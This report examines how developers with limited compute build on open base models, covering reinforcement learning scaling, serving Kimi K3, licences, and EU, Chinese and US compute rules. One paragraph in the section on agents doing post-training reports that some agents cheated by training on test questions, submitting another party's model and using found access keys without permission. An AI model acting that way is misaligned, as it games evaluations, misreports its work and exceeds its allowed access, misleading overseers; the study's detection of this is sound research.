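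### Ord's estimate and Epoch AI's reply

A developer can improve a reasoning model by giving it more reinforcement learning or by letting it write more tokens for each question. The second method uses inference compute, the computing needed to run a finished model. In November 2025, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compared the returns from the two methods using charts OpenAI had published for its reasoning models o1 and o3.

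| What OpenAI increased | Increase in compute | AIME score, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| o1's inference | 100 times | 20 to 80 |
| o1's reinforcement learning | 100 times | 33 to 66 |
| Reinforcement learning, from early o1 to o3 | 10,000 times | 26 to 88 |

If the score rises by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in compute, one can work out how much reinforcement learning it takes to go from 20 to 80:

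- o1's chart: 2 × 60 ÷ 33 ≈ 3.6 powers of ten, or about 4,300 times
- chart of o1 and o3: 4 × 60 ÷ 62 ≈ 3.9 powers of ten, or about 7,400 times

By Ord's rounded figures, 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning gives about the same improvement as 100 times as much inference. By the same rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning gives about the same improvement as three times as many tokens per answer.

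The estimate assumes a straight-line trend between 20 and 80 per cent and that OpenAI's results are typical. Ord checked it on programming and science tests, where o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. That fits the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the ratio.

Ord attributes the rapid gains of 2025 to the tiny amount of reinforcement learning that laboratories started with. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9 per cent. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5.5. Ord therefore expected only one or two more large increases before scaling reinforcement learning required too much compute.

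Such poor returns would help a developer with few chips. On Ord's figures, a developer with a tenth of a leader's reinforcement learning compute could get the same results by letting its model write three times as many tokens per answer. It would pay for the extra tokens on every query, so this suits a developer with a few hundred users better than one with millions.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both the estimate and the idea that the extra cost will last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost was still only about a third as high.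 At Epoch AI's rate, costs fall by a factor of three in six to eight months. A small developer that needs three times as many tokens as the leader could then serve its model at the leader's original price, although the leader's costs would have fallen too. Epoch AI adds that the trend may make small distilled models look better than they are, since they tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work.

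Epoch AI also thinks that Ord's data are too thin to support the figure of 10,000. Ord took the slopes from a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on the compute axis, though he found a later version with relative numbers. Better training methods could also make the slopes steeper. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as GRPO did. If the same held for OpenAI's models, 100 times as much reinforcement learning would produce the gain that Ord estimates takes 10,000 times as much. Khatri's runs were far smaller than OpenAI's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

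Ord's exchange rate doesn't apply to tasks that a model fails no matter how long it works. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning has made some of these tasks possible, including many long software tasks. A developer who wants such skills needs either the training compute or a base model that already has them.

### Where the returns flatten

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to study how reinforcement learning scales. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others. The scores followed an S-shaped curve:

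score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, C is the compute used so far and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 1, for example:

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
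| 99 | 99% |

A developer who stops at nine times C_mid gets 90 per cent of the benefit. Reaching 99 per cent would take eleven times as much compute.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run and correctly predicted the model's scores up to 100,000. It left out roughly the first 1,500 hours because including them made the fit less stable. In shorter runs, it used the first 8,000 GPU-hours to forecast the next 8,000. With a stable method, a developer could therefore use the first half of a run to judge whether the second half is worth paying for. At $2.43 an hour, the B200 rate implied by Thomson Reuters' figures, the longest run would cost about $243,000. Harvey used more than twice as many chip-hours on Tenet. A well-funded start-up can afford reinforcement learning at this scale, but the model was small and most runs limited its rollouts to about 16,000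 tokens.

Different methods had different ceilings. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because it removed small mismatches between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them. Two newer rules for turning rewards into weight changes also had much higher ceilings than DAPO's. Changing the order of problems or the scaling of advantages mostly affected how fast the model reached its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues warn that a method that looks better on a small budget can end up worse on a large one. But they published their recipe, so a small developer doesn't have to repeat 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. It may still need its own settings, because *IsoCompute Playbook* found that the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the budget before levelling off.

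The curve describes one model on one set of data, and a better base can raise it. A later version of the 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports that, in the Khatri study, a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and then passed it. Shen and colleagues also found that lower pretraining loss predicted a higher ceiling in their smallest chess models. A developer whose scores have flattened may therefore gain more from a newer open base than from more chips.

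### What the leading laboratories spend

Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Its illustrative figures for GPT-4.5 are $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024 changed this ratio. Epoch AI estimates that they let a laboratory reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the estimate varies by benchmark and is based on limited data.

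Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would have risen from 1 per cent of pretraining compute in September 2024 to match it eight months later. xAI roughly fits this projection. On Ord's reading, the chart it showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level by November 2025.

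These laboratories don't appear to have published a split for their 2026 models. The best recent number from any developer is Cursor's figure of 85 per cent for its own share of Composer 2.5, but that includes continued pretraining, and Cursor got its base model free.

The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute determines what share of the work an open base saves a developer who wants to match a leader's full recipe at the same model size. When post-training took 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, the base covered 99 per cent of the total. When the two are equal it covers half, and if post-training grows to ten times pretraining it covers 9 per cent. Harvey and Thomson Reuters got useful models with far less compute than a leader uses because they needed to improve only a few skills. A developer who wants to match the leaders on every skill has to find the rest of the compute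 itself or wait for someone to release a model that has already had that post-training.

### Fitting Kimi K3 on chips

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and, according to Moonshot AI, stores its weights in a 4-bit format, which takes about half a byte each:

(2.8 × 10¹²) × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, but different tokens may need different parameters, so a fast service has to keep all of the model's parameters in chip memory.

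| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | 5 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 10 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 15 |
| H100 or H800 | 80 GB | 18 |

Chips usually come in machines of eight. One B300 machine can hold K3 with room to spare, a B200 machine would be almost full, and an owner of H100s needs three machines. Nvidia's catalogue page for K3 lists only Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, as supported. Earlier chips also lack circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so they must convert the weights to a longer format before using them.

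Every conversation needs memory too, because the model keeps a record of the tokens it has read and written. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, from LMSYS, the group behind a popular program for running models, puts the record at about 27 kilobytes per token, plus a fixed 54 megabytes per conversation. In the usual set-up, each of the eight chips keeps a full copy of the per-token record, so a coding session of 100,000 tokens takes up about 2.7 gigabytes on every chip.

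LMSYS replayed real coding sessions on eight GB300s, a version of the B300. The chips had room to store 1.5 million tokens in all, and throughput collapsed at 16 simultaneous sessions. Dividing the stored tokens among the chips raised the limit to 12.2 million. The eight chips could then handle 48 sessions and produced 541 tokens a second, or about 11 per session. At that rate, a service with 1,000 simultaneous sessions would need 21 groups of eight, or 168 chips, compared with the roughly 150 that Harvey used to train Tenet.

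A law firm with a few dozen lawyers online could manage with a single group of chips. A company that sells to the public may need several times as many chips for serving as it used for training, for as long as it offers the product.

Reinforcement learning runs into the same limit because each rollout is a long conversation. Harvey uses 64 rollouts per training step. If each reached 300,000 tokens and they all ran together, they would need room for 19 million tokens, more than eight GB300s can hold. The training program also needs memory. In LMSYS's training run on K3, generating rollouts took up to 225 gibibytes per chip and the training program took about 155. Each chip had 277, so the two had to run at different times.

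### What Cursor got from a hundred thousand chips

Cursor no longer has this problem because it joined SpaceX, with which it was already training a larger model from scratch on ten times as much compute. In June 2026, chief executive Michael Truell said at Cursor's first conference that the new model had 1.5 trillion parameters and had been trained on more than 100,000 chips, as 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026) reports. Truell also called scale the only lasting advantage at this stage, according to 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026).

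The result appears to be Grok 4.5, which came out on 8 July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the two companies jointly trained the general-purpose model, partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data about how programmers and agents work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests in the companies' chart, but the companies did not claim it beat their rivals' largest new models. Cursor left its own CursorBench out of the comparison because it had accidentally trained the model on an old copy of the code behind some of the questions.

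Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61 points on its general index, five more than Grok 4.5. That put it level with GPT-5.6 Sol, behind Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62, and just ahead of Kimi K3. Grok 4.6 and K3 each cost $0.84 per task to run.

On that index, two companies with more than 100,000 chips scored slightly higher than a model anyone could download. Cursor couldn't have counted on a downloadable model that strong when it began, since the best base it had used was K2.5. It also gained a model whose design and release schedule it helps to control. But a company with Cursor's old chip supply could have switched to K3 and come close to the same general score.

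The improvement from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 is better evidence that later training needs chips. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* attributes the improvement to a longer run of supplemental training, new worked examples that Grok 4.5 generated, and reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. The five-point gain took little more than a month. Cursor hasn't said how much compute each change used, and it still plans to release models of Composer's size alongside the larger ones.

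### Training with fewer chips

Changing all the weights of K3 would take far more memory than running it. A common training method, Adam, stores about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the latest corrections and running averages of earlier ones:

(2.8 × 10¹²) × 16 ≈ 45 terabytes

That would fill 156 B300s or 560 H100s before the model processed any text. Harvey's roughly 150 chips have about 43 terabytes of memory in total. LoRA, the method Harvey used, avoids most of this memory requirement because it trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

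LMSYS trained K3 with LoRA on 64 GB300s. After 12 hours of reinforcement learning, the model solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, up from 13. The test cut off answers at 4,096 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, so K3 probably improved little at mathematics and may mainly have learned to finish sooner.

The run is more useful for showing how much chip capacity can go unused. It took 60 steps of 64 rollouts each, for a total of at most 16 million tokens. At a generous 8 FLOPs per active parameter per token, that is 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 0.2 per cent of what the chips could have done in 12 hours at their 16-bit peak. LMSYS was checking that the software worked, and larger batches would keep the chips busier. Still, a small team working on a very large model can easily pay for far more computing capacity than it uses.

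LoRA makes it easier to split the work across several sites. After each step, the trainer has to send new weights to every machine that generates rollouts. Sending all 1.4 terabytes of K3 over a 10-gigabit link would take about 19 minutes, but with LoRA the trainer sends only the adapter. The rollouts sent back are small because they are mostly text. Some delay does no harm, as Khatri and colleagues got their best results with the trainer running up to eight steps ahead of the rollouts. A developer could therefore use spare chips in several cities, but each site would need enough of them to hold a full copy of the model.

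Developers can also rent the whole system. In the message Willison reproduces, Moonshot says Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' hosted platform for reinforcement learning and inference. Harvey also worked with Fireworks on Tenet. Customers of such a service avoid building software that is hard to get right. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* compares the engineering of reinforcement learning to that of mixture-of-experts models, where open projects still lag far behind the top laboratories, but says reinforcement learning is somewhat more approachable.

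Renting can reduce the cost of serving, even though it doesn't reduce the number of chip-hours and the supplier has to make a profit. LMSYS's software leaves K3's weights untouched and adds the adapter's effect separately, so a supplier could in principle serve several customers' models from one copy of K3. A firm with few users would then pay for a share of a group of chips instead of the whole group.

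### Agents that do the post-training

Small developers are often short of specialists as well as chips, and AI agents can now do some of the specialists' work. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small true base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100. The agents had to find data, write the training code and submit an improved model. They were tested with four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven target tests, including mathematics, programming and health advice.

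In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at short programming problems. It first tried to train on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time after nearly six hours, and started again with 20,000. It then fixed a missing file and trained a final round on 30,000. The score rose from 0 to 37.3 per cent. The run cost $4.62 in model fees and at most about $30 in chip time.

Across all 28 combinations, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 for the developers' own post-trained versions. Part of the agent's gain was easy to get without training, since adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised the base models' score from 7.5 to 18.1. The agents did much better on narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scored 67. The agent had to improve only that skill,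 while Google needed a model that was good at many things.

Newer agents have closed more of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports an average of 36.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol on one small base model, against 44.8 for the official version. That is about four-fifths of the official score, up from less than half for the best agent in March, although the March figure covers four base models. The agent again scored higher than the official version on function calling, 93.5 to 84.0, but far lower on creative writing.

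Some agents cheated in the March tests. They trained on the test questions, submitted a model that someone else had post-trained, or generated data without permission using access keys they had found. Rank and colleagues used another model to detect the cheating and gave the offending runs the base model's score. A small company that relies on an agent because it has no specialists may find such cheating hard to spot.

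These results concern models hundreds of times smaller than K3, so they are weak evidence about long reinforcement learning runs. Agents also save labour more than they save chips. The leading laboratories can use them too, and can give each agent more chips for experiments.

### Finding tasks worth training on

More chips help little once a model can solve its practice tasks, as Cursor found with Composer 2.5. For Grok 4.5, Cursor needed problems that even the best existing models failed. Engineers described each problem and how to check a solution, then large groups of agents built, tested and refined an environment for the model to practise in. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

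Epoch AI argues that even OpenAI could not have scaled up GPT-5's post-training much further in the time available, because it lacked either enough data or the compute for more experiments. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) is consistent with this account. It lists data and checker quality among the things that can raise a model's performance ceiling, while the number of rollouts mostly affects how quickly training approaches that ceiling.

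A specialist firm with its own experts and records, such as Thomson Reuters, may be better placed for post-training than a laboratory with more chips. Cursor likewise has a record of what programmers ask for and which changes they keep. A start-up without such resources can have agents build training tasks, as Cursor did, but it must pay for the agents' compute and for people who can tell whether the checker scoring those tasks rewards good work.

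## What release decisions, licences and laws allow a developer to do with an open base

Developers can save on pretraining by using an open base only if someone publishes a strong model on terms they can accept. A company that gives away one model can keep the next one private or attach conditions to it, and a government can restrict that model's release. Laws also determine when a developer who further trains another company's model takes on the legal duties of a model maker.

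### Who published what in 2026

The DeepSeek-V4 and K2-Horizon releases include true base models, but Kimi K3's doesn't. Commercial developers can work without one, as Cursor, Harvey and Thomson Reuters did when they started from post-trained models. But researchers who build on Kimi K3 will find it harder to separate the effects of their own training from those of Moonshot's. Starting from a post-trained model can also leave a developer with more training to undo. Retraining Qwen's values caused forgetting that Thomson Reuters might have partly avoided by starting from a true base.

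Alibaba now keeps the weights of its strongest models private. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the company published most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only as an online service. Chinese media described a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between engineers who favoured full release and managers who were more interested in revenue from the service. Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba had launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. ByteDance also keeps its Doubao models closed.

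Other companies have moved towards openness. Zhipu's flagship was closed in 2024, but its managers changed their minds after seeing how much attention DeepSeek-R1 attracted. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, told ChinaTalk that a Chinese company has to publish its weights to reach American customers because they won't accept its online service. In the United States, Amazon has published Ergo. A developer looking for a base therefore still has several suppliers, but can't assume that any of them will publish its next flagship.

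### The terms on Kimi K2.5 and K3

Kimi K2.5's licence lets a developer train the model further, sell the result and keep the new weights private. It is the permissive MIT licence with one added condition. According to a Hacker News comment that quotes the condition, any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". This also applies to products built on derived models. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, has the same wording for Kimi K2.

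Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes co-founder Aman Sanger calling the omission "a miss". Cursor had Moonshot's permission through their commercial partnership, but the public message that Willison reproduces doesn't include the terms, so it is unclear whether Moonshot waived the display condition or was paid.

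Moonshot AI kept the display condition for K3 and added a stricter one for companies that sell access to models. The new condition covers any company that lets outsiders run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Revenue unrelated to K3 counts towards the limit.

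Ordinary products with a model built into particular features don't count as selling access. Both conditions also disappear for purely internal use and for anyone who reaches K3 through Moonshot's own products or a certified partner. Some invented cases illustrate how the terms work:

| Use of Kimi K3 | Separate agreement | Display the name |
|---|---|---|
| A bank runs it for its own staff only | No | No |
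| A start-up with $5 million in yearly revenue sells access to a fine-tuned version | No | No |
| A cloud company with $1 billion in yearly revenue sells access to it | Yes | Only if the service passes the display limits |
| A code editor with $30 million in monthly revenue runs it on its own chips and sells no model access | No | Yes |
| The same editor uses a certified partner | No | No |

The exemption for internal use excludes any use that makes the model's outputs available to outsiders, so it doesn't cover a law firm that sends clients a memo drafted by K3. The firm wouldn't need a separate agreement unless it also sold access to the model. If it earned more than $20 million a month from the service, however, it would have to display the name "Kimi K3" on the service's interface, even though the service may not have an interface.

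These terms mainly protect Moonshot from cloud companies that would compete with it by selling its own model. They still affect a developer with few chips, who often has to rent a hosted system for training and serving. If a large host has neither certification nor an agreement, the developer must find another, and having fewer hosts to choose from could mean higher prices.

Some licences are much more restrictive. According to BestHub, MiniMax released M2.7 for non-commercial use only, and a business needs written permission to sell a product that uses the model or a fine-tuned version of it. A university saves as much compute with such a base as with any other, but a company must negotiate permission before it can count on the saving.

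### What happens if the releases stop

Withdrawing a model from a website doesn't remove the copies people have already made. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so a single large disk can hold them. The licence has no end date and no clause that lets Moonshot cancel it at will. If Moonshot published nothing more, Harvey could keep training and selling Tenet, but it couldn't get a free successor to K3 from Moonshot.

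The old base would then fall further behind every month. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in December 2026. If no better open model appeared, it would be more than 15 months behind by December 2027.

How much a developer loses in practice by keeping an old base depends on the task. A legal developer that stayed with Kimi K2.6 would have missed the very large improvement in K3, but Weibo and Cursor got strong results from older bases. An old base keeps its value longest when most of what customers pay for comes from the developer's own training.

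Better training methods also reduce the compute that an old base saves. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. Replacing K2.5, which took about 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would then take:

- after one year: 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- after two years: 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP

At 35 per cent of peak speed, Thomson Reuters' 368 chips would need about eight months for the original amount of training, but less than four weeks for the smallest amount. The factor of three is an assumption, and the developer would also need the know-how to use the better methods. Still, a company that lost access to new releases could eventually train a replacement for an old base, though replacing the current one would be much harder.

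### China's draft export controls

Many of the strongest open bases come from China, so Chinese export law matters to developers everywhere. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft list of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

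The draft controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offer simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Kimi K2.5, K3 and the Qwen models that Thomson Reuters used would therefore stay available. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not access to them through a website, app or programming interface.

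An outright ban would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents used in defence, core government work or critical information systems. Companies would be unlikely to publish such models anyway. The simplified licence matters more, because officials could use it to delay or refuse a release. A three-month wait for a licence would have nearly doubled Kimi K3's 95-day lag behind the closed models.

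The draft isn't final, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out. Moonshot still released K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks later. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, praised the release and said that open weights give businesses a capable base model without the expense of training one. Beijing evidently didn't intend to stop all large releases that autumn.

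The Chinese government also has reasons to let open releases continue. Cheung and Wang argue that they partly make up for China's shortage of chips, because developers around the world improve the models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 per cent of America's compute. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to popular models. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that releasing the largest models posed little danger to China, because few people had enough chips to run them at scale and the United States already had stronger models.

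These reasons are weaker for a model that officials consider dangerous or far ahead of its rivals. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Companies would register basic models, submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls, and generally keep the most sensitive ones private. The commerce ministry has also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on the most advanced models. The tiers were still a proposal in August, but if adopted they would most restrict the releases that bring a follower closest to the frontier.

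### The European Union's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the European market. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer who modifies somebody else's model may become a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the usual test:

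compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

A developer therefore becomes a provider when the base accounts for less than 75 per cent of the combined compute.

The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it doesn't have to document another company's training. Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their providers must notify the Commission, test for serious dangers, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

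The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so using 4-bit arithmetic does not reduce Cursor's total. When a company assesses systemic risk, it must include the compute used to train any weights it started from and to generate private training data, including examples it discarded. It may leave out failed experiments, evaluations and the training of a teacher model used for distillation.

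When a developer can't find out or estimate how much compute went into its base, the Commission substitutes fixed limits of one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a base with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose base. A developer can exceed the lower limit with a fairly modest training run.

### Composer 2.5, Tenet and Thomson under the rule

The compute estimates worked out earlier are enough to classify all three models, assuming that their makers offer them in the European Union.

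| Model | Compute in the base | One-third line | Developer's own training | Own training as a share of the base | Provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | about 570% | Yes |
| Tenet | about 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²² to 4 × 10²³ | 0.1–2% | No |
| Thomson, larger model | about 3 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²² to 5 × 10²³ | 3–17% | No |

Cursor is far above the threshold for counting as a provider. Its percentages might refer to chip-hours instead of arithmetic, but even if that overstated its own training compute threefold, the corrected figure would still be almost twice the base's compute. By the main estimate, Cursor's own training alone exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law presumes that Composer 2.5 has systemic risk, although K2.5's pretraining used less than that. Cursor could try to rebut the presumption by showing that Composer 2.5,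 as a model specialised for programming, doesn't match the most advanced models.

Harvey is far below the threshold. Its 150 chips, running at 5 per cent of peak speed, would have to train for about 12 years to reach it. Training K3 probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the resulting duties fall on Moonshot.

Thomson Reuters avoids a provider's legal duties only if it can estimate the compute used to train its Qwen base. The figure in the table is based on 30 trillion tokens of pretraining. Even the highest estimate of Thomson Reuters' own training compute would be below the limit unless Alibaba had used fewer than about 15 trillion tokens. If Thomson Reuters couldn't estimate the base's compute, the limit would instead be about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and even the lowest estimate of its own training compute would make it a provider.

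The rule is lenient for most developers with few chips. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the high threshold is meant to let the vast majority build on existing models without excessive regulation. But the guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

### What the classifications reveal about compute

The Commission wants to identify modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Thomson's results suggest that training well below the compute threshold can cause such changes. Using at most 17 per cent of the base model's training compute, Thomson Reuters made the model much more politically neutral and better at legal work, but apparently worse at refusing to rely on overruled precedents.

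Tenet is a clearer case of a model whose ability isn't reflected in its developer's own compute. Much of its strength in legal work comes from K3 and Harvey's harness, neither of which adds to Harvey's training compute. Distillation raises a similar problem, because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teachers of models such as VibeThinker-3B.

The Commission's case for a relative threshold also has a flaw. The Commission argues that larger models should have a higher limit because the same modification takes more compute on them, which is true of models with more parameters but not of models pretrained on more tokens. Kimi K2 and K2.5 both have 32 billion active parameters, so training either on a trillion new tokens takes the same compute. Yet K2.5's extra pretraining doubles the limit, from about 1 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that added 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would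 become a provider if it started from K2 but not from K2.5.

The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but defends using it because a company can calculate it easily, and can do so before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. The rule also covers the developer here that did by far the most training. Compute is a reasonable way to decide whom to ask for documents, but a poor guide to which of these three models is the most capable, or which one changed in a way that might harm its users.

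### California's law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a fixed total instead of a ratio. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

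For a model built on an open base, the sum is therefore:

base + further training > 10²⁶

Composer 2.5's training compute is about 4.0 × 10²⁵ operations, or 40 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53. Tenet's is less than 20 per cent of the threshold and Thomson's less than 4 per cent, so SB 53 does not treat any of the three as a frontier model. In Europe, however, Composer 2.5 is presumed to be a systemic-risk model, and Cursor is its provider.

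If open bases kept growing and one exceeded 10²⁶ operations, the sum would put every model derived from it over the threshold too, however little compute the second developer added. Kimi K3's training took only about a fifth of that many operations. According to PolicyRisk, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates, so a small company would still escape those.

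The legislature also recognised the limits of a threshold, warning in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose serious risks and require further legislation (AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. If the state funds the cluster, some developers could use it for the post-training they still have to do on an open base.

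### The abandoned American control on weights

In January 2025, the United States tried to control the export of model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an entry to the export rules, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The training compute threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and a company needed a licence to send such weights to any country.

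Published weights were exempt. National Law Review traces this to the general principle that American export law doesn't control publicly available software and technology. A company could therefore download an open base, train it further and export the result. If it kept the new weights private, however, the exemption covered only a limited amount of added training. Perkins Coie, a law firm, gives two limits, 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations (a quarter of the main threshold) and 25 per cent.

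Composer 2.5 would have exceeded both limits, because its developer added about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 85 per cent of the model's total. That total was still below 10²⁶, so the control would probably not have covered the model. A larger model built the same way could have needed an export licence if the company kept the weights private, but not if it published them, which gave developers who added a lot of training to an open base some reason to publish the resulting weights.

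Under a separate allowance in the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), approved data centres abroad could fine-tune a controlled model if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in its original training. That is slightly stricter than the European threshold of one-third, which serves a different purpose. The European threshold determines who must document a model, while the American rule limited where powerful closed models could be developed.

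None of this took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the government announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the government also told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. In August 2026, Cheung and Wang wrote that the US government still had no legal tool for controlling weights.

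American policy has since moved both towards and away from restricting open models. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models, the Treasury threatened sanctions, and 77 companies and organisations asked the government in a letter to avoid broad restrictions on open weights. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the government's voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models apparently excludes open ones.

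Unlike a withdrawal, a ban on using Chinese models could make it illegal for a company to use weights it already has. K3's licence would not protect the company, since it requires users to obey the law. An American developer worried about a ban could start from Amazon's Ergo, but by Raschka's December figures, Ergo is 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.
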